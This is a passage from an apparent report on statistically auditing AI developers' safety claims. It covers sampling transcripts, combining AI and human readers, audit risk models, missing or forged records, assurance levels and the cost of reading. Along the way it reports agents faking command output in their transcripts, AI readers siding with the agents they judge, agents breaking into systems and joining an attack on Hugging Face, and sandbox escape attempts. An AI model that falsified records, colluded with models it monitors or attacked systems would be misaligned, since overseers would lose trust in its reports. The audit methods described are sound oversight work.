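Suppose an AI reader rechecks 600 recorded refusals, declines to judge 30 and finds no errors in the other 570. If the inspector ignores the 30, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.53% on the error rate. That is close to the 0.5% that would bring the true compliance rate to 1%, the highest the inspector would accept. But if all 30 are wrong, the error rate in the sample is 5%. The inspector can settle this by having a person read the 30. If nobody can read them, the inspector should report the best and worst cases, as for missing runs. *JudgeSense* reports worst-case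 bounds of this kind and notes that they are wide when the AI reader often declines.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used a different rule. If a judge refused to score a scenario under one method, they dropped it for all the methods they were comparing. This keeps a comparison fair, but it would not help an inspector estimate a rate, because the dropped scenarios may be the worst ones.

A software fault can also turn an unread transcript into a false result. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about biology research, one judge labelled 1,335 of 2,298 replies "non-responsive". The researchers looked at the affected replies and found long technical answers. Their original definition of a refusal included non-responsive replies, so the fault made some models appear to refuse far more often than they did. The same fault in claim A would make a dangerous model look safe.

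In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found similar faults in their own software while checking safety benchmarks on two small models. In one test, the program that extracted answers could interpret only 44% of them and counted the rest as incorrect. A later repair introduced another fault, which they found only by inspecting the detailed outputs. Neither fault would have been visible in the final scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) is more open about unusable judge output. It excludes 30 of 210 responses from its statistics for this reason but keeps their rows in the published data, with the judge's fields left blank. An inspector should also keep unscored transcripts in the data and state how many each reader failed to score.

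### METR's AI readers at OpenAI

The transcripts at OpenAI were so numerous and so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". The investigators spent roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI on the work. According to Hall and Thompson, the investigators had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for faster access, and their limit rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

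METR warned that its AI readers may have made errors that nobody caught, and that their biases had probably influenced the investigators' impressions. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models under investigation, often "uncritically adopt[ed] the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Such a reader would probably have low sensitivity in runs where the agent gives a persuasive reason for breaking the rules, which is where an inspector needs sensitivity most. The inspector could give one AI reader the full transcript and another only the agent's actions, then have a person read the runs on which they disagree.

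METR also said that its methods would not have protected it if the AI readers had been deceptive. Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether a model is more lenient towards other models from the same company. Until there is evidence on this, using AI readers from at least two companies is an easy precaution.

The investigators reduced some errors by using broader categories. One classifier was especially bad at telling two kinds of cheating apart, so METR combined them in its results. For claim B, a reader that cannot reliably distinguish a serious escape attempt from a trivial one may still be able to identify runs that contain either, and a person can then sort them.

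METR also found that the agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. Even a perfect reader would misjudge a run if the relevant part of its transcript were false, so the inspector should compare a sample of transcripts with logs that the agents could not change.

### Combining AI and human readers

In two-phase sampling, an AI reader, which is fast but makes many mistakes, sorts all the transcripts into flagged and unflagged groups. People, who are slower, then read a random sample from each group. This is stratified sampling with the AI's verdicts defining the strata, so the estimate remains unbiased even if the AI reader is poor, provided the people judge correctly.

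Suppose the AI reader flags 2,000 of the 100,000 agent runs for cheating. People read 200 of these and confirm cheating in 60. They also read 400 of the 98,000 unflagged runs and find cheating in two.

| Group | Runs | Runs people read | Cases found | Runs each case represents | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 400 | 2 | 245 | 490 |

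The estimate is 1,090 cases of cheating, or about 1.1% of runs. Its standard error is about 350, and nearly all of that comes from the unflagged group, so the inspector should spend any extra time there. The sample also shows that the AI reader caught only about 55% of the cheating, which the inspector could not have learned from the flags alone.

Weighting the sample can greatly change the estimated sensitivity. Mohl and colleagues aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. People confirmed an unclear answer format in 20 of the transcripts they read, and GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of those, an apparent sensitivity of 70%. But people had read a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts, so each of the six missed cases represented many others. Weighting reduced the estimate to 25%.

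Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, is another way to combine the two. The inspector averages the AI reader's verdicts on all the transcripts and corrects the average with a random sample that people have also read:

estimate = AI's average on all transcripts + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) in the sample

For claim C, suppose the AI reader regrades all 100,000 attempts and counts 33% as solved. People then read 400 random attempts. They reject 20 that the AI accepted and accept four that it rejected. The correction is (4 − 20) / 400, or −4 percentage points, so the estimate is 29%. The standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 2.3 if the inspector used only the 400 human verdicts. People would have to read about 1,400 attempts to reach the same precision without the AI. The 95% interval still runs from 26.6% to 31.4%, so the inspector would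 need more readings to rule out a true figure below 28%.

The method works well here because the AI reader agrees with people on 94% of attempts. If its verdicts were no better than a coin toss, the standard error would be about 3.4 points, which is larger than it would be without the AI. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving the AI's verdicts less weight when they agree poorly with people's, much like the control variates in risk-limiting financial audits.

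Prediction-powered inference is less suitable for claim A, where errors are rare. If people and the AI agreed on all 600 sampled refusals, the differences between their judgments would not vary, and the usual formula would give a sampling error of zero. The inspector would do better to use the rule of three.

Lawyers use that kind of reasoning in an elusion test. In American lawsuits, each side generally has to hand over documents relevant to the case, which can mean searching millions of emails. Software picks out the emails that seem relevant, and lawyers read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many relevant ones eluded the search.

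Suppose an AI reader flags 2,000 of 100,000 runs for possible escape attempts, and people check all of them. They then read 3,000 random unflagged runs and find no attempts. The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on the rate of attempts in the 98,000 unflagged runs, or about 98 runs. If people recognize only 80% of the attempts they read, the limit rises to about 120.

Without the AI reader, 3,000 clean readings sampled from all 100,000 runs would have given an upper bound of about 100 attempts, so screening barely improves the bound on undetected attempts. Screening helps because it may find attempts among the flagged runs, and a single confirmed attempt would refute claim B.

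The elusion rate can also be low even when the screen is poor. If people confirmed 50 attempts among the flagged runs and 98 more remained among the unflagged runs, the AI reader would have caught only about a third of the attempts. The inspector should report the possible number of missed cases next to the number found, rather than only reporting that 99.9% of the unflagged runs are clean.

In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical appointments, a panel of AI models rejected many suspected omissions from the notes. An AI model reread 40 of the rejected cases and judged that the panel had been wrong about three (7.5%). The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 20%, so as many as one in five rejected cases might have been real omissions. The model that reread the cases had also served on the panel, so it was checking its own vote whenever the panel had been unanimous.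 An inspector should give the unflagged sample to people who have not seen the AI reader's verdicts, and mix in some flagged transcripts so that they do not expect every transcript to be clean.

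## Combining the tests into an audit opinion

After the tests, an inspector has an upper limit on the error rate from each sample, a count of runs without transcripts, and an estimate of how often the readers miss errors. People who rely on the inspection need to know what these results together imply about each claim. Financial auditors have a model for combining several kinds of evidence, which can help an inspector plan a sample, but some of its assumptions may not hold for AI records.

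### The audit risk model

An appendix to PCAOB's AS 2315 gives the model as

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

Audit risk (AR) is the chance that an error larger than the tolerable amount remains undetected after all the auditor's work. Inherent risk (IR) is how likely such an error would be if the company had no controls. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the error. AP is the chance that the auditor's analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, also miss it. TD, the risk of incorrect acceptance, is the chance that the sample misses it too.

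The auditor decides how much audit risk to accept, estimates the inherent, control and analytical risks, and solves for TD. In the appendix's example, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100%, and estimates control risk at 50% and analytical risk at 30%. TD is then 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. An auditor with no other evidence would have to keep TD at 5%. If control risk were 10% and analytical risk 50%, the auditor might not need a sample.

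For claim A, the developer's inherent risk might depend on how hard the replies are to grade. The developer's controls might include a second grader, and the inspector's analytical procedures could compare graders and dates. With the risks in the worked case, the inspector would need only about 220 error-free refusals, instead of about 600, to test for a 0.5% error rate.

That saving depends on judgments that may be wrong. If the developer's controls and the inspector's comparisons were useless, the audit risk after 220 readings would be 33% instead of 5%. The inspector can test the controls by planting errors before the developer's own checks and counting how many they catch. Without such evidence, setting all three risks at 100% is safer. PCAOB presents the model as a planning aid that some auditors find useful, not as a formula that includes every factor.

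The appendix also calls the risks independent, although its definitions don't require independence. It defines AP as the chance of missing an error that the controls have already missed, and TD as the chance of missing one that has escaped both. Multiplying the risks is correct if the inspector estimates them this way, but it is easy to estimate each one separately. Suppose one team at the developer grades the replies, reviews the grades and supplies the data for the inspector's comparisons. A mistake in its grading instructions could make the controls and the comparisons miss the same errors. If the comparisons miss 30% of errors and the controls miss all of those too, 30% of errors escape both, not 15%. The audit risk is then 10%, and the inspector would need about 360 readings to bring it back to the intended 5%.

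The model also assumes that non-sampling risk is negligible. If readers recognise only 80% of the errors they read, then at a 0.5% error rate they would find no errors in 220 readings 41% of the time, instead of 33%.

Audit risk, like the 5% risk of a single sample, is not the chance that an accepted claim is wrong. If 100 submissions all started with a serious error, the controls in the worked case would fix 50 of them and another five would pass with the error, so five of the 55 accepted submissions, or about 9%, would be wrong.

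### Testing many claims at once

A system card can contain dozens of claims. Suppose 20 of them are each wrong by exactly the tolerable amount, and the inspector tests each with a separate sample at a 5% risk of incorrect acceptance. The chance of rejecting all 20 is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance that at least one false claim passes is 64%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the inspector would have to test each claim at a risk of about 0.25%. For a claim with a tolerable error rate of 0.5%, this doubles the required sample from about 600 error-free readings to about 1,200.

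This is the worst case. If only two of the 20 claims were wrong, the chance of accepting at least one of them would be about 10%. But a single faulty grader could make all 20 wrong. About 19 would then fail their tests, and the inspector should not accept any that pass until the developer has explained the failures.

Testing many claims also makes it harder for a careful developer to pass every test. If each of 20 sound claims has a 92% chance of passing, all 20 pass only 19% of the time. A single verdict on the whole system card would therefore be misleading. Financial auditors can add up the projected errors from all their samples because the errors are all amounts of money, but an inspector can't add a compliance rate to a coding score. The inspector should report the result for every claim tested, including those that failed.

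### Records the developer cannot produce

Suppose the inspector draws 750 refusals for claim A and the developer cannot find three of them. Under the PCAOB's rule for tests of amounts, the inspector could ignore the missing records only if counting them as errors would not change the conclusion. Here it would, because the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.4% with no errors in 750 readings but about 1% with three, which would allow a true compliance rate of about 1.5%. If three of the 400 attempts in a sample for claim C were missing, they could change the estimated success rate by at most 0.75 percentage points, which may not matter.

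The inspector can look for a backup of the missing transcripts, or for copies held by an outside company that graded the replies. Rerunning the tests is not a good substitute, because the model might refuse this time even if it complied before. The inspector should not draw other transcripts as replacements either, because the developer could then lose unfavourable ones without penalty.

Sometimes the developer has no transcripts for a whole group of runs. The PCAOB tells auditors to set a lower tolerable error for the part they sample, to allow for errors in the rest. If 5,000 misuse tests had no transcripts, all 5,000 might have been compliances. The inspector could then tolerate only about 4,550 wrong refusals instead of 9,500, and would need to read about 1,240 transcripts without finding an error instead of 600.

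A developer may also refuse to hand over records that it has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. This would remove the incentive to withhold bad results, but an inspector may find it hard to judge whether a refusal is justified without seeing the record.

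### Signs of fraud

Suppose the plan for claim A allows one error in 950 refusals. One sampled transcript contains a refusal, but the outside grading company's copy of the same reply contains instructions for making a poison. If the inspector counted this as one error, the claim would pass.

The PCAOB says that discovering fraud "ordinarily requires a broader consideration of possible implications" than discovering an error. The altered transcript casts doubt on the other 949 readings, because a well-forged refusal looks the same as a genuine one. Whoever rewrote this reply may have been able to rewrite others and bypass the developer's controls. The inspector should therefore stop relying on those controls and compare every sampled transcript with a copy that the developer cannot edit, then find out who had access to the file and what other claims they worked on. The mismatch could have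 an innocent cause, such as a fault in copying files, so the inspector should suspend the conclusion on claim A but not yet accuse anyone.

An AI agent, rather than the developer's staff, may have falsified a record. At OpenAI, some agents had learned to fake the output of their own commands, and the fake output appeared in their transcripts. METR's first search for deception missed this. After the investigators came across examples in follow-up work, they searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96 successful cases, in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small tests and easy to spot. The new search also missed some known cases, so METR thinks the real share is somewhat higher.

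### A model opinion

The opinion below is for the invented submission. The inspector's readers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, so their estimated sensitivity is 80%. An outside grading company's log lists every misuse test. The developer's scheduler log lists 102,000 agent runs, of which 2,000 crashed and left no transcript.

> Claim A, that the model complied with 0.5% of harmful requests, is supported within the agreed limit of 1%. The inspector read 750 randomly chosen refusals and found no errors, which limits the true compliance rate to 0.9% with 95% confidence if the readers made no mistakes. If the readers caught only 80% of errors, the limit rises to 1.0%, and at 66%, the lowest plausible figure, it rises to 1.1%. All 1,900,000 tests in the outside grading company's log have transcripts. This conclusion covers the developer's own requests to the named version of the model, and real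 attackers may write more effective ones. Claim B, that no agent tried to leave its sandbox during any run, is not confirmed as worded. The inspector found no attempts in 2,000 runs flagged by an AI reader or in 3,700 others chosen at random, which limits the number of runs with an attempt to 77 with 95% confidence if the readers made no mistakes. If the readers caught only 80% of attempts, the limit rises to 97, still below the agreed limit of 100. The conclusion does not cover the 2,000 crashed runs, any of which could have contained an attempt. It applies only to the 500 tasks tested and the agreed definition of an attempt. Claim C, that agents succeeded in 30% of attempts, is not confirmed within the agreed range of 28% to 32%. An AI reader regraded all 100,000 attempts and people checked 400 of them, which gives an estimate of 29% and a 95% interval of 26.6% to 31.4%. If the crashed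 runs were all failures or all successes, the true rate could be as low as 26.1% or as high as 32.7%. These figures assume the human verdicts are correct, but the inspector did not measure how often people misgraded an attempt. The conclusion concerns success under the agreed grading rules, not general skill at software engineering.

Claim C may still be true, since the estimate is inside the agreed range. If the estimate stayed at 29%, people would have to check about 2,250 attempts to bring the lower end of the interval up to 28%. The inspector should have chosen that larger sample at the start.

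The opinion should also explain how the inspector got the work. A reader would want to know, for example, whether the developer had dismissed a previous inspector. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside organisations from 0 to 2 on how fully they described their context. The reports averaged 1.15 for their procedures, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the company chose and paid the evaluators. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work.

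### Levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. They usually word a limited-assurance conclusion negatively, such as "we found nothing to suggest that the figure is wrong". Reasonable assurance requires more evidence and supports a positive statement that the figure is right in all important respects. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies.

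| Level | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of tests through an API, company documents and some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with samples of test logs, wider interviews and repeats of some internal evaluations | Problems outside the sampled areas, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
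| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable but thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed technical and organisational advances.

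Sampling alone cannot reach even AAL-1, because auditors at that level run their own tests on the model. The model audit examines test records more closely than AAL-1 requires and resembles AAL-2 in that respect. To reach AAL-2, the inspector would also have to repeat some of the evaluations, interview staff and check that the tested model is the one the public uses. At AAL-2, auditors still assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. A random sample provides good evidence that those areas are representative within the sampling frame, but not that the company isn't deceiving the auditors.

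A statistical confidence level is different from an assurance level. An inspector who read all two million transcripts would eliminate sampling risk but still would not know whether the developer had a more dangerous model it never mentioned. At higher assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues combine random samples of logs with compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power, and with whistleblower protections. They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The opinion on claim A, for instance, should lapse if the developer retrains the model.

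### How access limits an opinion

The terms of METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI show how limited access can restrict a conclusion. METR reports that OpenAI planned a two-day visit and later invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives a narrower period of 7 to 13 July, when nearly all the records the investigators reviewed were made.

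Both periods leave out relevant events. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly. The agreement also excluded the questions of whether the agents had used the board to attack other targets and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could therefore conclude that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but not that this was the agents' only attack.

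OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators were allowed to describe the terms of the work and to state whether redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions. They said that the report noted every important redaction. Without that statement, readers could not tell a trivial redaction from a serious one.

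The investigators praised the access they were given, calling OpenAI "very forthcoming" and saying the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. They accepted free computing credits but no payment. They acknowledged that their work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that not wanting to discourage future invitations had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. The extra visits support their praise. Their draft after the first visit said that they could not draw confident conclusions, but OpenAI supplied much more complete data after they pointed out gaps.

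Anthropic has since offered METR broader terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six team members have company computers, office space and internal tools, but not customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. These exclusions would not prevent METR from sampling test transcripts, but could keep it from checking claims about how customers use the model. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified.

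Infobae reports that evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish. If a company used such a power to block critical reports, the published ones would be a biased sample, even if every evaluator had worked carefully. An audit opinion should therefore state whether the developer could have blocked its publication.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims and report publicly. This approach would suit the kind of opinion described above, which reaches a separate conclusion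 on each claim.

### Reading time and cost

The estimate below assumes that a misuse test takes five minutes to read and an agent run takes 30. At 250 words a minute, 30 minutes is enough to read a transcript of about 10,000 tokens.

| Work | Records | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading refusals for claim A | 750 | 5 | 63 |
| Reading flagged runs for claim B | 2,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
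| Reading random unflagged runs for claim B | 3,700 | 30 | 1,850 |
| Regrading runs for claim C | 400 | 15 | 100 |
| Reading planted errors in misuse tests | 50 | 5 | 4 |
| Reading planted errors in agent runs | 50 | 30 | 25 |

Regrading takes only 15 minutes because people have already read the same runs for claim B. The PCAOB allows such dual-purpose samples if the auditor evaluates each result separately. The inspector has to include flagged and unflagged runs in proportion to their shares of the whole set to keep the sample of 400 representative.

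The reading takes about 3,040 hours. Planning, matching lists, second opinions and writing the report might add 20%, for a total of about 3,650 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, the work costs about $550,000. An AI reader would also have to read the 100,000 agent runs twice, once to look for escape attempts and once to regrade the answers. At $5 per million tokens, that adds about $10,000. The total is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-1, but does not cover any new tests of the model.

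Longer transcripts would make the estimate much higher. If agent runs averaged 100,000 tokens, each would take five hours to read, and reading the 5,700 runs for claim B would cost about $4.3 million. Many of the transcripts at OpenAI contained several million tokens. METR's $400,000 in credits is about $300 for each of its 1,300 transcripts, although that included many repeated searches. At that price, AI analysis of 100,000 runs would cost about $30 million.

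Time could be a bigger obstacle than money. If the developer released a model every four weeks and the inspector had to finish before the next release, the audit would need about 23 full-time people. Claim B accounts for more than 90% of the reading. If the inspector only had to show that fewer than 1% of runs, rather than 0.1%, contained an escape attempt, about 370 random unflagged runs would be enough. That would save about 1,670 hours of reading, or $250,000, but the opinion could no longer rule out several hundred escape attempts.
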